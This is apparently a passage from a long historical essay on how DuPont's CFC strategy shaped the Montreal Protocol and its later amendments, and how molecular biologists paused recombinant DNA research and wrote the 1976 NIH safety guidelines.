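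Maxwell and Briscoe see DuPont's 1988 decision as merely speeding up a move to substitutes that the company had begun in 1986. By 1988 DuPont had restarted its research and could hope for a market for substitutes, which made giving up CFCs much less costly than it would have been in 1980. But when the senators wrote to Heckert, he passed up an easy opportunity to say that DuPont would end production, which suggests that its managers had not already decided to do so.

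## What the Montreal Protocol achieved and what DuPont gained and lost

A binding rule can benefit the public, those who asked for it, both or neither. The airlines of 1938 got the protection they wanted, and passengers paid higher fares as a result. For DuPont, the fair comparison is with what would have happened without the treaty. Even if it earned less from substitutes than it once had from CFCs, it could still have done better than under a strict American law that did not apply to its European rivals.

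### Countries outside the treaty

A country could have undermined the Montreal Protocol by staying out and exporting cheap CFCs, or refrigerators containing them. The treaty therefore required its members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later also products that contained CFCs.

Suppose a country makes 200 refrigerators and exports half of them. It earns $30 on each with CFCs and $20 with a more expensive substitute. If it can export freely, it earns $6,000 outside the treaty and $4,000 inside, so it stays out. If all its foreign customers have joined, it can sell only at home if it stays out and earns $3,000, so it joins. It earns more by joining once members account for more than two-thirds of its exports, so the trade restrictions would have been a weak incentive to join a treaty with few members.

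Almost all the countries that made or used CFCs on a large scale signed in 1987. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) argue in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that this gave the treaty immediate force. Marco Gonzalez, one of the four co-authors, led the treaty's secretariat, so they are not detached observers. They also point out that many of the factories using these chemicals in developing countries belonged to multinationals from member countries and made goods for export to rich countries. Such factories would have had reason to change even if their host country had never signed.

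Poorer countries had a fair complaint, since they had used few CFCs and would have to pay for expensive replacements. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra cost of switching. If a refrigerator made without CFCs cost $10 more, for example, the fund would cover the $10. By 2009 all 196 states had ratified the treaty.

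The fund is still running, but with less money. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million carried over unspent, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year figure was $965 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that developing countries would need at least $1.23 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

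### From a 50 percent cut to a phase-out

The cut agreed at Montreal was too small to protect the ozone layer, but the treaty let governments deepen it without negotiating a new one. They did so repeatedly, and extended the treaty to HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and to HFCs, which contain no chlorine but warm the climate.

| Agreement | CFCs in developed countries | Other chemicals |
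| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut by half by 1999 | Limits on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | Limits on two solvents; non-binding goal of ending HCFCs by 2040 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | HCFCs added to the binding limits, with some uses allowed until 2030 |
| Vienna, 1995 | No change | HCFCs to end by 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment |
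| Kigali, 2016 | No change | HFCs to fall by 80 to 85 percent |

In February 1992, President George H. W. Bush set the end of 1995 as the US deadline for phasing out CFCs, ahead of the London schedule.

Falkner argues that companies' decisions about technology, more than science or politics, persuaded governments that a phase-out was possible. DuPont's announcement of March 1988 split the industry, and other producers had to decide whether to follow. Hoechst, the largest German producer, earned only about 0.5 percent of its revenue from CFCs. It followed DuPont that December, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut. In April 1989 it set 1995 as its target and asked its government to seek the same reductions across Europe. Germany pressed the rest of the European Community for a 1995 deadline. The Community had resisted strict limits before Montreal, but it was soon asking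 for faster cuts than the United States was.

Falkner probably gives companies too much credit. Dugoua found that patent counts rose only after the treaty, so regulation drove much of the research that later made stricter regulation look affordable. Governments also chose carefully whose technical advice to take. According to Andersen and colleagues, the head of the UN Environment Programme allowed industry experts onto the treaty's technology panel but looked mainly for people from organizations that had already promised to give up the chemicals. In 1991 the panel expected CFC use to fall to half its 1986 level in 1992, three years ahead of the London schedule.

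### The ozone layer since

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. CFCs last for decades in the air, so ozone recovers much more slowly than production falls. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the expected dates for a return to 1980 levels, taken from the 2022 international scientific assessment: about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

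The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery. At its worst in 2025, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals were still as high as in 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

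The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 percent of the feedstock would escape. They put the actual figure at about 3.6 percent, and found that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if feedstock use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 percent escaped. The researchers estimate that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

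Even with that delay, the treaty has been a clear success for the public. It is harder to say how much DuPont's request contributed to that success. The limit DuPont requested in 1986 would have let CFCs keep building up in the air. The company helped the public mainly by making a treaty easier to agree on, and then by breaking with other producers in 1988.

### What happened to DuPont's markets

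DuPont spent more than $30 million on research into CFC alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest effort in the industry according to Falkner. By 1993 it had put more than $500 million into substitutes, including new plants. In 1988, commercial production of HFC-134a, the main new refrigerant, was not expected before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI.

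DuPont had a smaller lead than this suggests. Thirteen producers pooled their safety testing in late 1987 and early 1988, so rivals shared the cost of finding out which chemicals were toxic. More seriously, many customers did not want a new chemical from DuPont at all.

Electronics manufacturers used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards and had called it essential. The US military required CFC solvents for the equipment it bought, and chemical companies warned that CFC-113 would be especially hard to replace. But in 1988 AT&T and a smaller company, Petroferm, announced a cleaner made from a natural product. Other manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or changed their soldering so that boards did not need cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The solvent was a tiny part of a computer's cost, and electronics companies did not depend on chemical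 companies for ideas.

European aerosol makers also disappointed chemical producers, who had offered them HCFC-22. Once a few brands advertised their spray cans as "ozone friendly", the rest switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper.

DuPont did much better in refrigeration, where appliance makers worked closely with their chemical suppliers and waited for them to provide a replacement. But Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, and within a few years these had 90 percent of the German household market. Hoechst, which had given up CFCs early and expected to sell HFCs instead, lost much of its home market as a result. In the US, safety rules unrelated to ozone protected DuPont by keeping hydrocarbon refrigerators out of American kitchens.

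Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 percent of the uses that once needed ozone-depleting chemicals had gone to HFCs and similar products. By the earlier rough calculation, DuPont had to replace between 15 and 45 percent of its old volume to be no worse off. But the 2017 estimate measures uses rather than volume, and people now buy far more air conditioners, so we can't tell from these figures whether DuPont made money.

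Falkner thinks the industry's HFC strategy paid off in refrigeration, but says chemical companies lost "a profitable niche market" in CFCs. That description hardly fits DuPont, whose margins were thin.

### The tax on CFCs

The treaty made CFCs scarcer, so producers could charge more for them and collect a windfall. Congress responded with a tax that began in January 1990 at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs and reached $5.35 by 1995.

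The tax took profits that DuPont might have made on CFCs, but it also helped DuPont sell substitutes. In 1987 CFCs sold for roughly $1.50 a kilogram, and experts working for the EPA estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make, or $4.50 to $7.50. The initial tax of about $3 a kilogram raised the price of CFCs to about $4.50. At that price the cheapest substitutes would have been competitive, and later increases in the tax made CFCs more expensive than most alternatives.

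### DuPont's later requests

DuPont did not keep asking for stricter rules after March 1988. In January 1990 it told Congress that moving the end of CFC production up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". The quotation comes from the Cry Wolf Project, a site that collects industry warnings about regulation. The site took it from a 2009 congressional report. One phrase is limited evidence of what DuPont told Congress, but it is consistent with the company's doubts that year about the 1997 deadline Europeans wanted.

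By 1991 DuPont was encouraging a faster phase-out. It was starting to produce its new refrigerant in new plants, so it had less reason to want customers to delay switching. New measurements also showed more ozone loss than expected, so scientific evidence could again explain part of the change.

The United States ended most CFC production six months before the date DuPont had warned about. The worst problem was repairing the air conditioners in about 140 million cars, which needed CFCs. Manufacturers were only starting to install new systems in 1994, the year DuPont planned to stop making CFCs. The car makers complained to the government, which asked DuPont to continue for another year. Higher repair bills would have been a real cost, but much less disruptive than DuPont had predicted. DuPont's production in 1995 is weak evidence of bad faith, since the company had planned to stop before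 the law required it and continued at the government's request.

DuPont's lobbying over HCFCs shows its commercial interest more clearly. In 1988 scientists warned that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable, but DuPont expanded production anyway. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy warned governments against hasty cuts in HCFCs and HFCs, and the EPA assured the industry that it would try to protect HCFC-22. At Copenhagen in 1992, American negotiators won permission to use HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030. DuPont's argument was reasonable, because customers might have kept CFCs longer if they feared losing the replacement as well, but the company also had factories to pay for.

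ICI, by contrast, put more of its money into HFCs and told the British government that customers could switch to them early. European governments then argued for faster limits on HCFCs, while the United States resisted. In the mid-1980s, the United States had pushed for limits on CFCs and European governments had resisted. This fits Salop and Scheffman's prediction that a company will favor a rule it can meet more cheaply than its rivals, although ICI's lobbying was not the only influence on European policy.

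### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

Switching to HFCs protected the ozone layer but worsened global warming. In 2016, HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without new limits, annual HFC emissions would have nearly tripled by 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

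The Kigali Amendment requires developed countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, with later dates for developing ones. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified it. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Enforcement still depends heavily on what countries report, and the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a particularly strong greenhouse gas, than their reports account for. In November 2026 governments responded by encouraging members to share measurements voluntarily.

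Several large HFC producers supported the amendment, including Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015, and Honeywell, which had merged with Allied-Signal, DuPont's old rival in CFCs. Both had developed HFOs, newer refrigerants that break down quickly and do little to warm the climate. They held important HFO patents, and a worldwide limit on HFCs would help them sell HFOs. American producers were also losing sales to cheap Chinese HFCs and had asked for duties on them. The Alliance, which had warned against hasty limits on HFCs in 1989, also supported phasing them down.

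They also asked Congress for a domestic law, and the makers of air conditioners and refrigerators joined them. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 requires the EPA to cut HFC production and imports by 85 percent by 2036. The EPA gave most of the permits free to companies that were already making or importing HFCs. This fits Stigler's account of regulation, because established companies received a valuable right that newcomers mostly had to buy. The law also cut emissions. Supporters wanted the United States to ratify the Kigali Amendment too, partly because members must stop trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined it from 2033. The Senate approved it in 2022.

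In 2025 the EPA proposed to relax some of its deadlines for new equipment, including supermarket refrigeration, without changing the separate limit on total HFC supply. Grocers welcomed the extra time. Companies that had already redesigned their products had less reason to, because competitors could keep selling older models. If stores keep buying equipment that needs HFCs while the supply falls, HFC prices will rise, and some of the grocers' savings will go to the companies that hold the permits.

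## How biologists paused their own experiments and wrote safety rules, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 eleven molecular biologists who worked on recombinant DNA promised to put off certain experiments, asked scientists everywhere to do the same, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write safety guidelines. No rule yet required them to wait, and they were competing hard to be first with discoveries. DuPont, by contrast, went on making CFCs while it asked for a treaty to limit them.

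### Tumor-virus DNA in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to find out whether SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40's DNA into the bacterium *E. coli* by joining it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. If the bacteria copied the combined DNA as they multiplied, the laboratory would have as many SV40 genes as it wanted.

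*E. coli* also lives in the human gut. When Mertz described her plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, was appalled, and he telephoned Berg on June 28. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack wanted Berg to use a virus that could not grow in "a bug that grows in your gut". Pollack feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes might escape and spread from person to person.

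Nobody knew how likely this was. SV40 made human cells in a dish look like tumor cells. It had also contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, but by 1973 the limited data showed no increase in cancer among the several million people who had received them.

Berg was annoyed and argued back. He then asked other colleagues, most of whom also opposed the experiment, and late in 1971 he postponed it. Mertz had already decided to give it up. She later said that she did not want to be responsible for a disaster, even if the chance of one was minute.

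Their restraint meant giving up work they could have done. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, showed that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends wherever it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it will join. This made recombinant DNA easy to produce. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Mertz used the method to make the molecules she had planned. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put them into *E. coli*, she said she had destroyed them in a steam sterilizer.

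Stanley Cohen, a geneticist down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the same enzyme on plasmids that made bacteria resistant to antibiotics. By March 1973 they had joined two of these plasmids and grown the combined plasmid in *E. coli*. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to put frog DNA into bacteria, and Berg heard about it only after they had finished. He was upset because his own group had lost the credit for being first to clone a gene.

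Berg had been in much the same position as a firm whose rival is less careful, because a laboratory that stopped alone clearly could lose its lead. But Cohen, Boyer and Morrow were not ignoring Pollack's warning. They used no tumor virus, and Morrow chose frog DNA partly because it seemed safe.

### From one laboratory to the whole field

Cohen wanted to keep the result quiet until he and Boyer had published it, but Boyer described it in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the dangers.

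The discussion took about half an hour on the last morning. The scientists still there voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and by a smaller majority to publish their request. In their letter, Singer and Söll warned that the new technique could create plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", some of which might endanger laboratory workers and the public. The letter appeared in *Science* that September.

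The Academy asked Singer who should lead the study, and she suggested Berg. On April 17, 1974, he met six colleagues at MIT: David Baltimore, James Watson, Daniel Nathans, Sherman Weissman, Norton Zinder and Richard Roblin. Berg recalled Zinder saying that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do the experiments.

The committee published its letter in July 1974. It made four recommendations:

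1. Scientists throughout the world should join the committee in voluntarily deferring two classes of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them.
2. They should carefully weigh any plan to join animal DNA to the DNA of a plasmid or a bacterial virus.
3. The director of NIH should set up a committee to evaluate the hazards, develop ways to reduce them and write guidelines.
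4. Scientists from around the world should meet early in 1975 to decide how to proceed.

Type I experiments, the first class to be deferred, would create new plasmids that could make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or newly able to produce toxins. Type II experiments, such as the one Mertz abandoned, would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids or other viruses.

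The committee could have asked for stricter limits on the experiments in its second recommendation, which were arguably also dangerous because animal DNA might contain hidden tumor viruses. Baltimore later explained that the case against them was vaguer and that pressing it would have made the whole letter harder for scientists to accept.

Only seven people had met at MIT, and none of them was a plasmid specialist. Cohen arrived the next day and learned what they had decided. He worried that the letter would single out his field, and he threatened to write a separate letter with Boyer. Berg then invited both of them to sign his, along with Davis and David Hogness, another Stanford biochemist. Cohen and Boyer, the two scientists best placed to break the moratorium, both signed.

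Philip Handler, the Academy's president, did not want the document to look like a private letter from the scientists to their colleagues. His reviewers also shifted the emphasis of the drafts from the signers' own sacrifice to the need for everyone to join them.

### Why the moratorium held

Grace (2015) concluded that scientists universally observed the moratorium even though many disagreed with it. She wrote her study, *The Asilomar Conference*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. Her evidence is what Berg and Singer, who had helped to lead the effort, wrote decades later, and nobody had the job of inspecting laboratories in 1974. Fredrickson does not report a breach either, but he was not a detached witness, because he became director of NIH in 1975 and was responsible for its guidelines.

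Compliance with the moratorium was probably very high, though no one could have known whether it was complete. The best evidence comes from scientists who stopped or delayed their own experiments. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop the Type I experiments he was already doing. Watson, who soon turned against the moratorium he had signed, complained of being depressed because he did not know when he could start his own experiments.

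The committee had asked for only a limited pause, and most recombinant DNA work could continue, including experiments like Morrow's. The letter also gave a date for a conference, and the moratorium lasted only about seven months. Scientists could wait that long without ruining their careers, particularly if their competitors were waiting too.

The field was also small, and its leaders had signed. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought such an agreement would be much harder to reach in a larger community under more commercial pressure. This is plausible, though the field was already growing. EcoRI had made the technique so easy that a high school student could do it, as Berg later remarked. A pause of several years might therefore have depended on many people who had never met Berg or Singer.

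Funders also helped. In the summer of 1974, the French government's research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews. In the United States, on the day Berg announced the letter, the director of NIH promised prompt action on it. NIH did not enforce the moratorium, but by Baltimore's estimate it provided more than 90 percent of the field's research money. A biologist who ignored the letter would have had to ask NIH, and the colleagues who reviewed its grants, for more money.

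Competition for scientific credit probably discouraged biologists from breaking the moratorium. Biologists get credit for a discovery by publishing it in enough detail for others to repeat it, so anyone who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have had to reveal it to get the credit. This made the moratorium less like a prisoner's dilemma and more like an assurance problem, in which each person prefers to cooperate if the others do. Companies are different because they can profit from a discovery without publishing it.

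### Who went to Asilomar

The conference that the letter called for took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. (Berg had organized a smaller meeting there in 1973 on the hazards of tumor viruses.) About 150 people took part, some 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg asked for suggestions but made the final list himself, mostly of scientists who worked in the field. A few worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists also attended, after agreeing to publish nothing until the conference ended.

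Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. He and Berg told Grace that scientists had no special authority on these subjects, and that participants could agree only because they kept to scientific questions. But one of the conference's working groups thought military use might be the greatest danger, and called for a treaty to ban it.

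By keeping to scientific questions, the organizers also excluded people who might have asked who should control the research. They briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz. When one of them asked him about the risks of mixing animal and bacterial DNA, he proposed discussing eugenics and who decides the direction of research. They did not invite him. Science for the People, an activist group he belonged to, sent the conference an open letter calling for public participation and a longer moratorium, but the conference did not formally discuss it.

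Even on the narrow question of safety, the guest list lacked expertise, since few of those present had much experience with epidemic disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had that experience, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience with such organisms. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, thought the organizers should have asked for nominations from specialists in infectious disease and the environment, but he conceded that they might then have lost control of the discussion.

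### Three panels and a bacterium that could not escape

Berg's committee had asked three panels to recommend safety rules before the conference. The panel on plasmids and bacterial viruses, under Richard Novick, produced a long report that sorted experiments into many classes. The panel on animal viruses misunderstood the schedule, arrived without a report, and drew up two pages. Most of its members thought that existing precautions for tumor viruses were enough for most experiments. Andrew Lewis of NIH wrote a minority report by himself, saying that work with animal viruses should wait for safer bacteria and plasmids. A day later the panel amended its report to support safer bacteria too.

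The third panel considered animal and plant DNA. It gave its highest hazard rating to "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and puts the fragments into bacteria without knowing which genes they contain. The rating dismayed many scientists who wanted to do such experiments, because few laboratories were secure enough.

Everyone had a stake in which experiments the rules would restrict. Berg was struck by how readily scientists saw the risks in other people's experiments and not in their own. Pollack admitted that he was free to worry about Berg's experiment because his own career did not depend on such work. If it had, he said, he would probably have found a way to rationalize the experiment.

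On the second day, Watson called for an end to the moratorium. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the past six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, then asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard. That afternoon he led a session on breeding bacteria that would die if they escaped the laboratory. Adding this safeguard to physical containment made agreement much easier. A group who worked on a bacterial virus called lambda stayed up that night and had designed a safer version by morning.

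### The lawyers and the vote

On the last evening, three lawyers told the scientists what legal consequences they might face if somebody got hurt. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg to let him speak, explained negligence and strict liability, under which people can owe damages even if they were not careless. He added that the secretary of labor might have the final say over safety in their laboratories. The scientists were used to NIH, where other scientists helped write the rules, and the idea of labor inspectors arriving unannounced alarmed them. Their reaction surprised Dworkin, because lawyers would have found his talk elementary.

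Berg later called that session the turning point. Until then, he said, some people had been ready to say it was no big deal and carry on. The organizing committee worked through the night on a statement and gave everyone a copy in the morning.

The committee had planned to avoid a vote because it expected to lose. It intended to present the statement as its own report to the Academy, with the conference only advising. But Brenner asked the audience to vote on whether work should resume with proper safeguards, and an overwhelming majority raised their hands in favor. After that, Berg allowed votes on other points while people argued about the details. One man shouted that the committee had "prostituted" his panel's report.

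Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement as lunch approached. Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Observers counted four or five votes against. Fredrickson names five dissenters: Cohen, Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and two specialists in bacterial viruses, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky.

The scientists agreed less than the vote suggests. Anderson voted yes, but only because he had not had time to consider the issues and did not want to be completely negative. Cohen said people who disagreed were afraid to speak, and Boyer called the week a nightmare. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who had wanted more caution, thought the published statement differed in several important ways from the draft they had voted on. Nearly all of the scientists seem to have preferred some rules to none, but they agreed much less on what the rules should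 be.

### Matching containment to risk

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent over a year on permanent ones. When a draft in July 1975 weakened some of the precautions, 48 biologists signed a petition against it, and the committee wrote another draft. NIH issued its Guidelines on June 23, 1976.

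The Guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment, such as putting the genes for the most potent toxins into bacteria. For the rest, they combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment, graded from P1 to P4, was meant to keep bacteria in the laboratory. Biological containment, graded from EK1 to EK3 for work with *E. coli*, was meant to ensure that any escaped bacteria would die or fail to pass on the new DNA.

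| Physical containment | Biological containment |
| --- | --- |
| P1: an ordinary laboratory with good habits | EK1: K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does poorly in the gut |
| P2: limited access and no pipetting by mouth | EK2: a weakened strain; in laboratory tests, at most 1 cell in 100 million keeps the new DNA alive outside special conditions |
| P3: air flows inward, and risky steps take place in safety cabinets | EK3: an EK2 strain that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |
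| P4: airlocks, sealed cabinets, and a shower on the way out | |

Suppose a biologist wants to find the insulin gene with a shotgun experiment. If the DNA comes from a frog, the Guidelines require P2 and EK2, because frogs are only distantly related to humans and their viruses are unlikely to infect people. Rat DNA requires P3 and EK2. Human DNA is the most likely to contain a virus that harms humans, so it requires either P3 and EK3 or P4 and EK2. A better-tested bacterium can thus make up for a less secure building. But nobody had an EK3 strain ready in 1976, so the biologist would have needed one of the country's very few P4 laboratories.

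The effects of the two safeguards multiply. A liter of dense culture may hold a trillion bacteria. If one in a million gets out of the building, a million escape. If only one in 100 million of those can survive with its new DNA, there will be, on average, one survivor for every 100 such cultures.

This calculation depends on what fraction of the weakened bacteria die. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that they were hardier than people believed. Scientists had disabled them by removing genes for making essential nutrients, but Church and his colleagues found that they could live on the contents of burst ordinary *E. coli*. An escaped bacterium would meet ordinary *E. coli* in a gut or a sewer. If one in 10,000 survived there, the same liter would produce 100 survivors, 10,000 times as many as in the first calculation.

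Recombinant DNA turned out to be far safer than the biologists had feared, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have prevented a disaster. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat, but says the benefit depends on the disaster. If a dangerous organism escapes every month, precautions that halve the number of escapes will halve the harm from a mild stomach bug, but if the first escape would destroy civilization, they will only delay that by about a month. The Guidelines also improved ordinary laboratory safety. Many biochemists had been pouring bacterial cultures down the sink, which horrified colleagues trained to handle dangerous germs.

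### Who had to obey

NIH made the Guidelines a condition of its grants, and a university that broke them could lose its funding. This made them binding on nearly every academic biologist in the United States, although they were neither a law nor a formal regulation. Two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, also required their grant holders to comply.

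A company that took no NIH money could legally ignore the Guidelines. Critics pointed this out at a public hearing before NIH issued the Guidelines. It had become a practical concern, because Boyer had helped found Genentech in April 1976 to make drugs such as insulin with recombinant bacteria.

Baltimore and Berg both told Grace that companies followed the Guidelines anyway, and Berg thought they did so more carefully than almost any university. He gave two good reasons: companies could afford secure laboratories, and neighbors would have picketed any firm that seemed to be neglecting safety. But Baltimore and Berg had helped create the system, and nobody could require a company to show what it was doing, so their word is weak evidence that every firm complied.

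Making the rules a condition of funding did not guarantee that university researchers followed them either. In 1977 a reporter called Boyer about a rumor of a breach at UCSF. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher trying to clone the insulin gene there, had used a plasmid before NIH certified it. Yi writes that Ullrich mistook the committee's approval of the plasmid for certification. The university investigated only after the rumor spread.

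Stanford suggested using a patent to make companies follow the NIH Guidelines. It had applied for one on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Cohen told a meeting in 1976 that Stanford would make compliance a condition of a license. This could work only if the government granted the patent and Stanford was willing to refuse licenses to companies that would not comply. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, had written that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists.

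### Harm, liability and control

Berg expected his experiment to be useful and at first thought it was safe, but he gave it up in 1971 because colleagues persuaded him that it might not be. Since he faced no threat of a lawsuit or a new law, his decision is strong evidence that fear of harm was real. He told Grace that the members of his 1974 committee believed the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none of them could say the risk was zero. A person who thinks an epidemic of cancer is very unlikely can still sincerely want to wait a few months before running experiments that might cause one.

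He also had reason to doubt that laboratories could contain their viruses. After the 1973 conference he had his own staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40, a sign of exposure, though none had fallen ill. At that conference, Francis Black of Yale had said that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting for progress against cancer. Watson replied that the dead might easily be people who had nothing to do with the research.

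Fear of liability came later. Dworkin spoke seven months after the letter, when the panels had written their reports, so his talk cannot explain why the biologists paused or asked NIH for guidelines. But it probably explains why some who had resisted rules accepted them the next morning. Sinsheimer was disturbed that many of his colleagues seemed to care more about being sued than about giving somebody cancer.

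The restrictions may also have served private interests. Krimsky suggests that leading scientists grew more worried once less skilled ones could use the technique. That would fit Stigler's theory that established firms want to keep newcomers out, and requiring expensive laboratories would certainly have favored established scientists. But the signers restricted experiments they wanted to do themselves, and a seven-month pause does little to keep anyone out. Plasmid researchers had a more specific complaint. Stanley Falkow, a member of Novick's panel, felt that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with bacteria, while virologists had the most influence over the rules. Berg was effectively a virologist by then, although the pause on Type II experiments had stopped his own kind of work too.

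The patent was a clearer conflict of interest. Stanford was trying to patent a technique while some of its best-known scientists advised everyone else to go slowly with it. Cohen said he would gain nothing personally, and Berg had doubts about patenting academic work. But Berg knew about the application before Asilomar and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Most of the scientists who voted there did not know about the application.

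The wish to keep control was open from the first morning at Asilomar, when Baltimore told the audience that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Brenner warned repeatedly that doing nothing would look self-serving and bring in the government. Boyer thought the attempt to avoid regulation was self-serving too. After the conference, Novick wanted to publish his panel's full report, but the organizers refused because it might look like a minority opinion. The wish to keep control explains the guest list and the hurry to agree much better than fear of harm does, since inviting an expert on epidemics or arguing for another month might have made the rules safer.

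It also helps to explain why the biologists went to NIH rather than Congress, which could have bound companies as well as universities. NIH funded their work, took their advice and could relax the rules as the evidence changed. That flexibility was a good reason to choose NIH when nobody could measure the risk. But if the experiments were as dangerous as the biologists said they might be in their 1974 letter, they were just as dangerous in a company's laboratory, and the biologists had asked for rules that did not cover companies.

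## Why biologists who had sought guidelines fought a federal statute

By the summer of 1977, many of the biologists who had wanted NIH to write safety rules were fighting a bill in Congress that would have applied much the same rules to companies as well as universities. These positions are consistent if the biologists cared a great deal about who was in charge of the rules.

A biologist could sincerely want strict limits on recombinant DNA work and still not want Congress to set them. When a profession writes its own rules, its members decide what is dangerous and can change their minds as they learn more, but they are only one of several groups with a say when legislators write the rules. The NIH Guidelines fell somewhere in between, since a committee of scientists had drafted them but a government agency enforced them.

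### The dispute in Cambridge

Biologists first saw how outsiders might restrict their research when Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In June 1976 a local weekly warned of "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing. It took place on June 23, the day NIH issued its Guidelines. Two weeks later, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. The council later extended the moratorium until February.

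The council also wanted a board to advise it. The city manager decided against combining supporters and opponents of the research because he thought this would set members against one another (City of Cambridge, 1976). He instead picked residents with different backgrounds, including a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors. The eight members heard about 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. They decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

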